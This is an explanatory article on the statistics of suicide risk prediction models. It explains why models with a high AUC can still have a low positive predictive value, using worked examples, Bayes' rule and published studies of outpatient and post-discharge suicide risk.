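# Why suicide risk models can have a good AUC yet a low positive predictive value in clinical screening

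## What is a suicide risk model, and how is its accuracy measured?

A suicide risk model is a formula or algorithm that uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability that they will attempt suicide, or die by suicide, within a stated period. Most of these models draw on health records, and their number has grown quickly. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review, found 167 models, and its search for new models ended in 2021.

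Doctors in other fields routinely use similar tools. The Framingham score, for instance, estimates a person's chance of developing cardiovascular disease in the next ten years, which can help guide a decision about statins. In mental health care, clinicians mostly judge suicide risk unaided, and their judgement informs referral, treatment and discharge. Researchers disagree about whether a model can improve on that judgement, and much of the disagreement is about which measure of accuracy to trust.

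### Risk scales and models built on health records

A risk scale, the older kind of tool, is a questionnaire or checklist that a clinician goes through with the patient or the patient fills in. Someone then adds up the points and compares the total with a cut-off. The screen version of the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, for example, covers suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Collecting the data takes staff time because they come from the patient on the day.

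Some scales that clinicians use for suicide risk were originally developed for other purposes. Whiting and Fazel (2019), in *How accurate are suicide risk prediction models?*, examined the 36 psychological scales that Carter, Milner and colleagues pooled in a 2017 review. Six rated intense affect, depression or anxiety, two were personality inventories and one screened for drug misuse.

A suicide risk model built on health records uses information the health system already holds, and a statistical procedure sets the weight of each fact. In *Applying Machine Learning Approaches to Suicide Prediction Using Healthcare Data*, Boudreaux, Rundensteiner and colleagues (2021) explain how researchers build such models. One of their two examples is a model that Gregory Simon and colleagues made from the records of seven US health systems, covering 19,961,059 outpatient visits by 2,960,929 patients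 aged 13 or over. For each visit, the researchers assembled up to five years of the patient's history, including age, sex, neighbourhood income, diagnoses, earlier suicide attempts, emergency care and psychiatric prescriptions. They separated events of the past 90 days from those of the past year and the past five years, since a recent crisis may matter more than an old one. Including combinations of these facts, there were 313 candidate variables.

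The researchers then recorded whether a suicide attempt or death by suicide followed each visit within 90 days. They used a regression to give each variable a weight and drop the variables that added little. The weights can then be used to estimate the probability of an attempt or death within 90 days of a new visit. Researchers also have to test such a model on patients whose records they didn't use to set the weights, because a formula with hundreds of variables can fit the quirks of one dataset and fail on the next.

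Many models are much smaller. The 167 models reviewed by Seyedsalehi and colleagues had a median of 13 predictors in their final versions, with a range of 2 to 8,071. The distinction between models and risk scales isn't sharp either. OxSATS, a calculator that estimates the 12-month risk of death by suicide after self-harm, has only 11 items and could be mistaken for a checklist, but its weights come from the records of more than 37,000 Swedish patients. Models can also use questionnaire answers. Simon's model included scores from the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9), a self-rated depression questionnaire, which noticeably improved its predictions even though they were available for less than a fifth of the sample.

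Health records are practical for screening because a computer can use them to score every patient. Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, ran a model on live records for 77,973 patients to estimate their risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days, without asking them any extra questions.

### What the models predict

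The outcome is the event a model predicts, such as death by suicide, a suicide attempt or self-harm. A suicide attempt is a non-fatal act of self-injury or self-poisoning with at least some intent to die. Self-harm is a wider category that includes suicide attempts. Seyedsalehi and colleagues define it as any intentional self-injury or self-poisoning, whatever the motive or degree of suicidal intent. Of their 167 models, 76 predicted self-harm, 51 predicted death by suicide and 40 predicted either outcome.

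Suicidal ideation means thinking about suicide, with or without a plan. Clinicians often ask about it, but it differs from the events above, and Seyedsalehi and colleagues left out models that predicted it. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) left out models that predicted only ideation from their meta-analysis of 53 studies, *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*.

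These outcomes differ widely in how often they happen. SAMHSA (2026), the US federal agency for mental health and substance use, estimated from its 2025 survey that 5.3% of US adults (13.9 million) had seriously thought about suicide in the past year, 1.8% (4.9 million) had made a plan, and 0.9% (2.3 million) had made an attempt. Among adolescents aged 12 to 17, 10.3% had serious thoughts, 2.9% (738,000) made an attempt, and 11.2% reported self-harm without suicidal intent. The self-harm group may overlap with the other two.

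Far fewer people die by suicide than attempt it. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) puts provisional suicide deaths in 2025 at 48,789. A later provisional count, in KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026), is slightly higher, at nearly 250 more than the 48,824 deaths in 2024. For each person who died, roughly 60 people reported an attempt and roughly 340 reported serious thoughts of suicide (own calculation, dividing the survey estimates for everyone aged 12 or over by about 49,000 deaths).

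The health records used to train a model include fewer suicide attempts than surveys do, because many attempts never reach a hospital. *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts* (Singichetti, Cammack and colleagues) cites a 2023 survey in which 9% of US high school students reported an attempt in the past year, while 2% reported one that a doctor or nurse had to treat. Emergency records can also miss attempts that staff did treat, if the notes lack detail. Patients whose attempts weren't recorded are counted as not having made one, so some of a model's apparent false alarms will be for patients who did attempt suicide.

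Combining outcomes can also make a model's accuracy misleading. Simon and colleagues found 24,133 suicide attempts and 1,240 deaths by suicide in the 90 days after a visit. If a model treated both as a single outcome, attempts would make up about 95% of the events (own calculation), and its accuracy would be a very poor measure of how well it predicted deaths.

### From a score to a flag

To sort patients into groups by their predicted probability, someone has to choose a threshold, the probability above which a patient is flagged as high risk.

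OxMIS, for example, estimates the probability that a person with severe mental illness will die by suicide within a year. Fazel, Wolf and colleagues tested a 1% threshold for the model in *The prediction of suicide in severe mental illness* (2019). In a test group of 16,387 people, 12,143 (74%) were below the threshold. Of the 139 people who died by suicide, 77 were above the threshold and 62 were below it. Only about 2% of the people above the threshold died by suicide in the following year. The researchers left the high and low categories out of their online calculator, which gives only the probability.

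Other models use a percentile as the threshold. Spittal and colleagues note that the 95th percentile is common, which flags the 5% of patients with the highest scores. This fixes the workload, so a clinic with 1,000 patients gets 50 flags whether those patients have a 10% or a 0.1% risk. A threshold set as a probability, like the 1% in OxMIS, fixes the level of risk and lets the number of flags vary. This kind of threshold only makes sense if the model is well calibrated, meaning its predicted probabilities agree with the rates researchers later observe.

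Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, object to treating a risk category as the model's result. Two patients just either side of a threshold have almost the same risk, yet one may get an intervention and the other not, and everyone above the threshold gets the same label however much their risks differ. Seyedsalehi and Fazel also argue that no single threshold is right for every use of a model. The choice depends on what a clinician will do when a patient is flagged and on how harmful a false positive or a false negative would be. For example, a clinician might reasonably want a higher estimated risk before admitting a patient who has plenty of support at home.

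### Screening and allocation

In screening, software flags a patient's record, and a clinician then asks about suicidal thoughts and makes a fuller assessment. The flag does not determine treatment, and a mistaken one takes up some time and may lead to an uncomfortable conversation. Walsh and colleagues described their model as an algorithmic screening test. US bodies differ on screening for suicide risk, even with ordinary questions. According to Spittal and colleagues, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, recommends asking all patients over 12 in behavioural health services about suicidal ideation, whereas the US Preventive Services Task Force has not recommended screening for suicide risk in primary care.

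In allocation, clinicians use a flag to decide who gets a scarce treatment, such as a psychiatric bed, close observation by nurses or intensive case management after discharge. Mistakes do more harm here, because a wrongly flagged patient may be admitted without benefit and an unflagged patient may miss care that would have helped. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises clinicians not to use risk tools to predict suicide or repeat self-harm, or to decide who should be offered treatment or discharged. *Suicide prediction, prevention, and the blame culture* quotes these rules in full.

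Some programmes offer more than a conversation but much less than hospital admission. *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* (Simon, Beck and colleagues, 2016) describes a trial that used answers to the PHQ-9 to identify outpatients for one of two outreach programmes. Because a flag can lead to such different responses, a judgement about a model's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what the flag is for.

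### Four measures and one table

In an invented group of 1,000 patients, 100 attempt suicide in the year after a model scores them. That year is the prediction window, the period over which researchers count the outcome. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of the group that has the outcome within that window, here 10%.

A shorter window means a lower base rate. Spittal and colleagues put the risk of self-harm after discharge from a psychiatric hospital at 6.5% over one year and 2.1% over four weeks. The group matters even more. Their one-year figures range from 0.01% for death by suicide in the general population to 16% for repeat self-harm among people who have just left hospital after self-harm. A base rate of 10% therefore indicates a high-risk group.

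Suppose that the model flags 80 of the 100 patients who attempt suicide, and 90 of the 900 who do not.

| | Attempted suicide | Did not attempt suicide | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 (true positives) | 90 (false positives) | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 810 (true negatives) | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flagged, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom it did not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Each calculation uses one column of the table, and the columns group people by whether they later attempted suicide, which nobody knows on the day of the visit.

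A clinician interpreting a flag needs the proportions calculated along the table's rows. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome, which here is 80 of 170, or 47%. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged people who do not have it, which is 810 of 830, or 97.6%. The NPV is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that flagged nobody would have an NPV of 90%, the share of the whole group who never attempted suicide.

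The same problem affects the most obvious measure, accuracy, which is the percentage of patients the model classified correctly. Here it is 89% (80 true positives and 810 true negatives out of 1,000 patients). A model that flagged nobody would be 90% accurate but would miss all 100 people who attempted suicide. Boudreaux and colleagues warn that accuracy may mean little when one group is much larger than the other.

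All four measures depend on the chosen threshold. With a lower threshold, the model would flag more of the 100 and more of the 900. Researchers therefore often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In the review by Seyedsalehi and colleagues, the median AUC for newly developed models was 0.82.

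The model in the table flags 80% of the patients who go on to attempt suicide and only 10% of those who do not, but most of the patients it flags do not attempt suicide. How accurate the model looks therefore depends on the measure used.

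## What does a high AUC show, and what does it leave out?

The AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows how a model's sensitivity and specificity change with the threshold.

### Drawing the curve

In an invented example, a model ranks nine patients from highest to lowest score. The patients ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th and 7th go on to attempt suicide, and the other five do not. To draw the curve, we start with a threshold so high that the model flags nobody, then lower it one patient at a time. At each step, we calculate the sensitivity and the false positive rate, which is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags (1 − specificity).

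| Patients flagged | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Top 1 | 25% | 0% |
| Top 2 | 50% | 0% |
| Top 3 | 50% | 20% |
| Top 4 | 75% | 20% |
| Top 5 | 75% | 40% |
| Top 6 | 75% | 60% |
| Top 7 | 100% | 60% |
| Top 8 | 100% | 80% |
| All 9 | 100% | 100% |

These points form a staircase from the bottom left corner to the top right when plotted with sensitivity on the vertical axis and the false positive rate on the horizontal axis. Each patient who attempts suicide moves the line up by a quarter, and each patient who does not moves it right by a fifth. A good model's curve climbs steeply near the left edge because most of the upward steps come early. A model that ranks patients at random produces, on average, a diagonal line with an area of 0.5 beneath it.

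The staircase has five columns of equal width, with heights of 50%, 75%, 75%, 100% and 100%. Their average height is 80%, so the AUC is 0.80.

### Comparing pairs of patients

Each column represents one patient who does not attempt suicide, and its height is the share of the four patients with an attempt who scored higher. The patient ranked 3rd, for example, scored below two of the four, so that column is 50% high. There are 20 possible pairs of one patient with an attempt and one without. The average column height is the share of these pairs that the model ranks correctly, which here is 16 of 20.

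Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, used real data to show that the AUC equals the proportion of normal-abnormal pairs ranked correctly. One reader rated 109 CT scans, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, on a five-point scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. Pairing each normal scan with each abnormal one gives 2,958 pairs. The reader rated the abnormal scan higher in 2,642 of them, counting each tie as half. That proportion, 0.893, is exactly the area under the curve when straight lines join its points. The result holds whatever the distribution of the scores.

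It also explains why the AUC doesn't depend on the base rate. Suppose there are 100 copies of each patient who does not attempt suicide, so the nine patients become 504. The model now ranks 1,600 of 2,000 pairs correctly instead of 16 of 20, so the AUC is still 0.80. But a threshold that catches three of the four attempts now produces 100 false positives instead of one, so the PPV drops from 75% to 3% (own calculation).

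Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, found the same in simulations of three models of differing skill. Each dataset had 10,000 cases, and the ratio of people with the outcome to people without it was 1:1, 1:9 or 1:99. Each model's median AUC across 1,000 repeats stayed the same at all three ratios.

A change in the base rate doesn't affect the AUC as long as the scores keep the same distribution among patients who attempt suicide and among those who don't. But moving a model from primary care to a psychiatric ward changes the kind of patients as well as the base rate. Many ward patients who never attempt suicide have the diagnoses and past admissions that raise a score, so they are harder to tell apart from those who do, and the AUC may fall.

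### Predicting attempts after 20 million visits

*Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* (Simon, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) gives examples of models with a high AUC. It reports four models built on the records of seven US health systems, one for each combination of visit type (mental health or primary care) and outcome (suicide attempt or suicide death). Simon, Johnson and colleagues fitted the models on a random 65% of the visits and tested them on the other 35%.

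For suicide attempts within 90 days, the AUC was 0.851 after mental health visits and 0.853 after primary care visits. For deaths by suicide, it was 0.861 and 0.833. The test sample for mental health visits contained 3,596,725 visits, and an attempt followed 22,329 of them (0.62%). A randomly chosen visit from those 22,329 would have a higher score than a randomly chosen visit from the rest about 85% of the time.

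These pairs are of visits rather than people. A patient who came every week contributed many visits, and a single attempt counted for each visit in the 90 days before it. The researchers also split the visits at random, so the same patient could have visits in both the training and test samples. They found no appreciable loss of accuracy in the test sample, but shared patients would tend to hide such a loss, so a test on entirely new patients would have been stricter.

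The 5% of mental health visits with the highest scores accounted for 43% of suicide attempts, and the top 5% of primary care visits accounted for 48%. This was an improvement on two earlier models for outpatient visits, whose top 5% accounted for between a quarter and a third of suicide attempts and deaths. Still, 57% of the attempts after mental health visits fell outside the top 5%, and an attempt followed only 5.4% of the visits inside it.

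### Why a model with an AUC of 0.85 misses most attempts at this threshold

Missing 57% of attempts is about what an AUC of 0.85 implies, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose that the scores of visits with a later attempt follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and so do the scores of visits without one. Both curves have the same standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, and their averages are *d* standard deviations apart. If we draw one score from each curve, the difference between the two scores is also normally distributed. Its average is *d*, and its standard deviation is √2, because the variances of independent scores add up. The AUC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

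AUC = Φ(*d* / √2)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. For an AUC of 0.85, *d* / √2 is 1.036, so *d* is about 1.47.

At a specificity of 95%, the threshold is higher than the scores of 95% of visits without an attempt. On a normal curve, that puts it 1.645 standard deviations above the average for those visits, and 0.18 standard deviations above the average for visits with an attempt (1.645 − 1.47). The share of visits with an attempt that score above the threshold is then Φ(−0.18), or 43%.

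The match is also close at other thresholds. We calculated the last column below from the specificity that Simon and colleagues observed and an AUC of 0.85.

| Mental health visits flagged | Specificity observed | Sensitivity observed | Sensitivity calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 99.1% | 16.8% | 18% |
| Top 5% | 95.2% | 43.7% | 42% |
| Top 10% | 90.3% | 58.3% | 57% |
| Top 25% | 75.2% | 79.2% | 78% |
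| Top 50% | 50.0% | 92.1% | 93% |

The scores don't need to be bell-shaped for this to work, and Hanley and McNeil warned that scores from regression equations often aren't. The ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores, so it is enough if some order-preserving transformation would make the scores in both groups bell-shaped.

At 95% specificity, the same formula gives a sensitivity of 18% for an AUC of 0.70, 32% for 0.80, 57% for 0.90 and 75% for 0.95 (own calculations). Even a model with an AUC of 0.95, well above the usual range for suicide risk models, would miss a quarter of the people with the outcome if it wrongly flagged only one in 20 of the others.

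### Different curves with the same area

The calculation above assumes two curves with equal spread, which the AUC alone doesn't guarantee. With an AUC of 0.85, the sensitivity at 95% specificity would be 17% if the scores of people with the outcome were half as spread out as everyone else's, and 56% if they were one and a half times as spread out (own calculations). A hospital that could follow up only a few patients would much prefer the model with 56% sensitivity, but it couldn't tell the two models apart by their AUCs.

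Richardson and colleagues simulated two models whose ROC curves crossed, with one model better at the highest scores and the other better at lower scores. The AUC could not distinguish the models, but plotting the curves made the difference clear.

The AUC averages sensitivity over every false positive rate from 0% to 100%, giving each the same weight. If the scores of cases and non-cases follow bell curves of equal spread and the AUC is 0.85, false positive rates above 50% contribute about 0.49 of the 0.85, and rates below 10% contribute only about 0.04 (own calculation). More than half of the AUC therefore comes from thresholds no clinic would choose. In the test sample of mental health visits, a false positive rate of 50% would have meant about 1.8 million false positives.

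One response is to measure only the left-hand part of the curve. Richardson and colleagues recommend this partial AUC for people who mainly care about the highest scores. In their simulations, the area up to a false positive rate of 10% separated the two models and still didn't change with the base rate. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues argue against the method in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024). They say that the tolerable false positive rate depends on the base rate and on sensitivity, so any fixed cut-off is arbitrary, and that the partial area loses the simple interpretation in terms of pairs. Their objection is a good reason not to treat 10% as a standard, but the full AUC is still a poor guide to the top of the ranking. Reporting sensitivity and specificity at several thresholds, as Simon and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

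### The precision-recall curve

Some researchers prefer the precision-recall curve, which shows the PPV (also called precision) at each level of sensitivity (also called recall) as the threshold changes. A higher curve is better, and researchers often summarise it by the area underneath (AUPRC).

The precision-recall curve differs from the ROC curve mainly in its baseline. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) explain in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that a model that ranks at random has an expected PPV equal to the base rate, whatever the threshold. This baseline is 0.5 if half the group has the outcome, and 0.09 if one person has it for every ten who don't. For suicide attempts in the 90 days after a mental health visit, it was about 0.006.

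*Reporting accuracy of rare event classifiers* (Pinker, 2018) used two bell curves of equal spread, one standard deviation apart, to show how the base rate affects AUC and AUPRC. When the base rate fell from 50% to 2.5%, the average AUC hardly changed (0.759 and 0.755), but the average AUPRC fell from 0.753 to 0.118. Real models of suicide attempts show the same gap. In *Evaluating the clinical utility of an easily applicable prediction model*, a study of adults in the general community, the median AUC over 100 rounds of testing was 0.80 and the median AUPRC was 0.106.

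An AUPRC of 0.106 can't be compared directly with an AUC of 0.80 because they are on different scales, and neither a PPV nor an AUPRC means much without the base rate. *Prediction of Suicide Attempts Using Clinician Assessment* reports models that identified two-thirds of the people who attempted suicide within a month. Their PPV was about 30%, only somewhat more than twice the sample's base rate. Simon and colleagues' model caught 79% of attempts after mental health visits with a PPV of just 2.0%, but that was more than three times the base rate in its sample.

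Researchers disagree about whether the precision-recall curve should replace the ROC curve when an outcome is rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that people can misread a ROC plot because a small false positive rate looks harmless even when false positives far outnumber true positives. Pinker recommends reporting the AUPRC, partly because the public may take an AUC of 0.95 to mean that a flagged patient has a 95% chance of the outcome.

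Richardson and colleagues point out that anyone who knows the base rate can calculate the PPV from any point on the ROC curve. At one point on the curve of a model they simulated, the PPV was 0.87 with 9 negatives for every positive and 0.39 with 99 negatives for every positive. Van Calster and colleagues add that the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) has no clear interpretation and leaves out true negatives, which matter in medicine because they are patients spared an unnecessary intervention.

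*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically how the AUC and AUPRC differ. If a model has ranked two neighbouring patients in the wrong order, correcting the mistake raises the AUC by the same amount wherever in the ranking it happened, but raises the AUPRC more if it happened near the top. The choice between the two measures therefore depends on whether mistakes at high scores matter most, and can't be made from the rarity of the outcome alone.

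In *Navigating extreme class imbalance in suicide risk prediction*, Kitchen, Belouali and colleagues (2026) used data on suicide deaths in Maryland to train models on different mixes of people who had died by suicide and people who had not. They then tested every model on the realistic mix in their data. With living patients from hospital discharge records as the comparison group, the AUC was 0.897 after training on equal numbers and 0.913 after training on the full sample, while the AUPRC rose from 0.045 to 0.246. The much larger change in the AUPRC suggests that the model improved mainly among the highest scores, which count for more in that measure. The living patients had randomly chosen dates in place of a date of death, so neither AUPRC can be taken as an estimate of performance in a clinic.

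Emphasising the highest scores can also make a model rank some patients less accurately. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups of patients with base rates of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly adjusted a model to raise either its AUC or its AUPRC. Raising the AUC improved the ranking in both groups, while raising the AUPRC favoured the group with the higher base rate. In the more realistic version of the experiment, raising the AUPRC made the ranking in the other group worse. A team that chose a suicide risk model by its AUPRC could similarly end up with one that ranks patients well if they have a history of attempts but poorly if they don't.

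### Calibration

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model's probabilities can be badly wrong without affecting it. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a cancer model whose probabilities are all divided by 100. Its AUC stays the same, but even a woman at extremely high risk would be advised against more extensive surgery.

In the 0.5% of mental health visits that Simon and colleagues' model scored highest, the average predicted risk of a suicide attempt was 13.0%, and the observed rate was 12.7%. If every prediction were divided by 100, the average for these visits would fall to 0.13%, but the AUC would still be 0.851. The researchers suggested a fuller assessment when the predicted risk is above 5% and a safety plan when it is above 10%, so with the smaller predictions no visit would qualify for either.

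An unchanged model can become poorly calibrated when it is used in a different population. Simon and colleagues warned that theirs could overestimate risk in health systems where suicidal behaviour is less common and underestimate it where such behaviour is more common. Seyedsalehi and Fazel note that OxSATS had an AUC of 0.77 on new patients and was reasonably well calibrated, whereas the calibration of some older risk scales can't be checked because they don't produce probabilities.

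### Labels such as "good" and "excellent"

Researchers often describe AUC values with labels such as "good" or "strong", but their scales differ. *Predictive modelling of deliberate self-harm and suicide attempts in young people* treats values above 0.8 as strong, 0.7 to 0.8 as good and 0.6 to 0.7 as sufficient. Other published scales would call 0.85 "excellent" or only "good". Seyedsalehi and Fazel argue that such labels are often arbitrary, citing *Interpreting area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (de Hond, Steyerberg and Van Calster, 2022). They also apply this criticism to opponents of suicide risk models who have said that the AUCs are too low for the models to be useful.

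Whether an AUC is high depends on the task and on the alternatives. The cancer model above, which estimates the probability that a known ovarian tumour is malignant, had an AUC of 0.91 in new patients. Predicting a future event is usually harder. According to Seyedsalehi and Fazel, the most promising models for predicting how patients in hospital with COVID-19 would fare had AUCs of 0.76 to 0.79. Simon and colleagues noted that their models had higher AUCs than models that used health records to predict readmission for heart failure or in-hospital death from sepsis.

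By that standard 0.85 is a strong result, and we can reasonably conclude that the records contain information about who is at risk. But it doesn't show whether a clinic should act when the model flags a patient. As Van Calster and colleagues point out, no AUC is high enough to establish that a model is useful, because the AUC doesn't account for how much harm false alarms and missed cases do.

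## Why does the rarity of suicide keep the positive predictive value low?

Unlike the AUC, the PPV depends on how common the outcome is. If almost nobody in a group dies by suicide, a model that wrongly flags even a small percentage of the rest will produce far more false positives than true positives.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the PPV from the sensitivity, the specificity and the base rate. True positives make up a share of the whole group equal to sensitivity × base rate. False positives make up a share equal to (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate). The PPV is the true positives divided by all the flags:

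PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The invented model flagged 80 of the 100 patients who attempted suicide and 90 of the 900 who did not, so its sensitivity was 80% and its specificity 90%. With a base rate of 10%, the formula gives a positive predictive value of 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%, which matches the count of 80 attempts among 170 flagged patients. The next table uses the same sensitivity and specificity with lower base rates in a group of 100,000 patients (own calculations).

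| Base rate | Patients with the outcome | True positives | False positives | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 8,000 | 9,000 | 47% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 4,000 | 9,500 | 30% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 800 | 9,900 | 7.5% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 80 | 9,990 | 0.8% |
| 0.03% | 30 | 24 | 9,997 | 0.24% |

The true positives fall in proportion to the base rate, from 8,000 to 24, while the false positives rise slightly. Once the outcome is rare, clinicians would have about 10,000 flagged patients to assess, regardless of whether 80 or 24 of them went on to have the outcome. The base rate in the last row is close to the risk of death by suicide in the 90 days after a mental health visit.

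### The version with odds, and a shortcut

Medical teachers often prefer a version of Bayes' rule that uses odds, which are the number of people with the outcome divided by the number without it. A base rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. This version also combines sensitivity and specificity into one number, the positive likelihood ratio (LR+), which is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). For the model above it is 80% / 10%, or 8. The rule is then a single multiplication:

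odds after a flag = LR+ × odds before the flag

Hanley (2025), in *The structure/logic of the Likelihood-Ratio-based formulae*, explains without algebra why the positive predictive value (PPV) falls when a condition is rarer. His example is a test with a positive likelihood ratio (LR+) of 16. If equal numbers of people have and don't have the condition, the test produces 16 true positives for every false positive. If only a third as many people have the condition as don't, it produces a third as many true positives for every false positive, or 16/3. The PPV drops from 94% to 84%, although the test is the same.

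A positive result from the suicide risk model, which has a positive likelihood ratio (LR+) of 8, multiplies the odds of suicide by 8. At a base rate of 10%, odds of 1 to 9 become 8 to 9, which gives a positive predictive value of 47%. At a base rate of 0.03%, odds of 3 to 9,997 become 24 to 9,997, which gives a positive predictive value of about 0.24%.

When an outcome is rare, its odds and its probability are almost the same number, so there is a shortcut:

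PPV ≈ LR+ × base rate

For rare outcomes, multiplying the likelihood ratio by the base rate approximates the positive predictive value. With a likelihood ratio of 8 and a base rate of 0.03%, this gives 0.24%, which matches the full formula. At a base rate of 1% it gives 8% instead of 7.5%, and at 10% it gives 80% instead of 47%, so the shortcut is unsuitable for common outcomes. It always overestimates, but by no more than a tenth of the true value when its answer is below 10% (own calculation).

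The shortcut also gives a PPV close to the one calculated from real counts. *Improving risk prediction for target subpopulations* tested a model of suicidal behaviour on 7,560 patients with multiple sclerosis, 52 of whom (0.69%) had the outcome. At a specificity of 95%, the model's LR+ was 4.6, so the shortcut gives a PPV of 0.69% × 4.6 = 3.2%. The model produced 12 true positives and 375 false positives, so its actual PPV was 3.1%.

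A positive likelihood ratio (LR+) of 10 is a common minimum for a clinically useful test. Spittal and colleagues calculated the PPV that a model with this LR+ would have at different one-year base rates. Among people discharged from hospital after self-harm, the PPV was 66% for repeat self-harm and 17% for death by suicide. For death by suicide, it was 4.8% among people discharged from a psychiatric hospital and 0.1% in the general population.

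These comparisons assume that a model's LR+ stays the same in a new group. Fanshawe and Fazel (2021), in *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, note that LR+ may vary with the base rate. But it would have to rise about 1,900-fold to offset the difference in base rate between repeat self-harm in a high-risk group and death by suicide in the general population (own calculation).

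### Attempts and deaths after outpatient visits

The models in *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* had similar AUCs, but the outcomes they predicted had very different base rates. Simon and colleagues reported each model's sensitivity and PPV when it flagged the 5% of visits with the highest scores. From these, we calculated how many visits were followed by a suicide attempt or death within 90 days. The table gives the rounded results per 100,000 visits.

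| | Attempts after mental health visits | Attempts after primary care visits | Deaths after mental health visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.851 | 0.853 | 0.861 |
| Visits followed by the outcome | 620 | 260 | 27 |
| Visits flagged | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| True positives | 270 | 125 | 13 |
| False positives | 4,730 | 4,875 | 4,987 |
| Missed | 350 | 135 | 14 |
| LR+ | 9.1 | 9.8 | 9.6 |
| PPV | 5.4% | 2.5% | 0.26% |

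In all three columns, a flag multiplied the odds of the outcome by 9 to 10. The model for deaths after mental health visits had the highest AUC, but its PPV was about 20 times lower than the PPV for attempts after the same kind of visit, and deaths were about 23 times less common than attempts. The two models for attempts had almost identical AUCs, but the PPV was less than half as high in primary care because attempts were less than half as common there.

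The figure of 27 deaths is approximate. Counting the visits that were followed by a death gives about 24 per 100,000, which would lower the PPV from 0.26% to 0.23%. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that medical examiners may fail to identify up to a quarter of suicide deaths. If a quarter were missed among both flagged and unflagged patients, the true PPV would still be only about 0.35% (own calculation).

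An attempt probably followed many of the 4,987 false positives for death by suicide, because the strongest predictors of attempts and deaths were similar.

### Shorter prediction windows

A shorter prediction window lowers the base rate, which lowers the PPV. Clinicians deciding whether to admit someone want to know the risk over the next few hours or days, but researchers usually test models over months or years.

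Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026), in *Suicide risk assessment*, estimated how the rarity of suicide affects the PPV for patients who have just left a psychiatric hospital. They used published suicide rates after discharge and assumed a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 79%, taken from an earlier meta-analysis. Over a year, the base rate was 0.48% and the PPV was 1.28%, with 77 false positives for every true positive. Over a week, the PPV was 0.15%, with about 660 false positives for every true positive. For a single day, the ratio was about 4,600 to one, but this estimate is rougher because they had no daily suicide rate and used the rate for the first week.

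Part of this fall is a matter of definition because, as Teismann and colleagues point out, a patient who dies by suicide three months after an assessment counts as a false positive at one week. They also used the same sensitivity and specificity for every window, although a model built to detect a short-term crisis might do better over a week than over a year. Still, *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* reports the same pattern, with a PPV for the top 5% of scores of 0.19% over 7 days and 1.6% over 180 days.

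### A tenfold increase in a small risk

Researchers often describe risk factors by relative risk, which is the risk in one group divided by the risk in another. A large relative risk can make it seem that most people in the higher-risk group will have the outcome.

Teismann and colleagues take an example from the psychologist Craig Bryan, who used a study of more than 80,000 people who had completed the PHQ-9, which includes a question about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself. About 1 in 3,000 people who answered "not at all" died by suicide within a year, compared with about 10 in 3,000 who answered "nearly every day". The risk was ten times higher, but 99.7% of the people who had such thoughts nearly every day did not die by suicide that year. The risk of a suicide attempt also rose about tenfold, from 0.4% to 4%.

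A relative risk of 10 is weaker evidence than a positive likelihood ratio (LR+) of 10. The relative risk compares the highest-risk group with the lowest, while the LR+ measures how much a flag raises the odds above the whole group's average. That average includes people who have suicidal thoughts, so it is higher than the risk for people who have none.

### Why an NPV near 100% proves little

The same rarity that keeps the PPV low makes the NPV look good. Simon and colleagues' model for predicting suicide deaths after mental health visits had an NPV of 99.9% at every threshold they reported, whether it flagged the top 1% of visits or the top half.

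At this base rate, a model that flagged nobody would have an NPV of 99.973%. The real model had an NPV of 99.985% when it flagged the top 5% (own calculations). The difference looks negligible, but the risk among unflagged visits was about half that among all visits (15 versus 27 deaths per 100,000). The NPV is therefore a poor measure of what the model did and didn't achieve.

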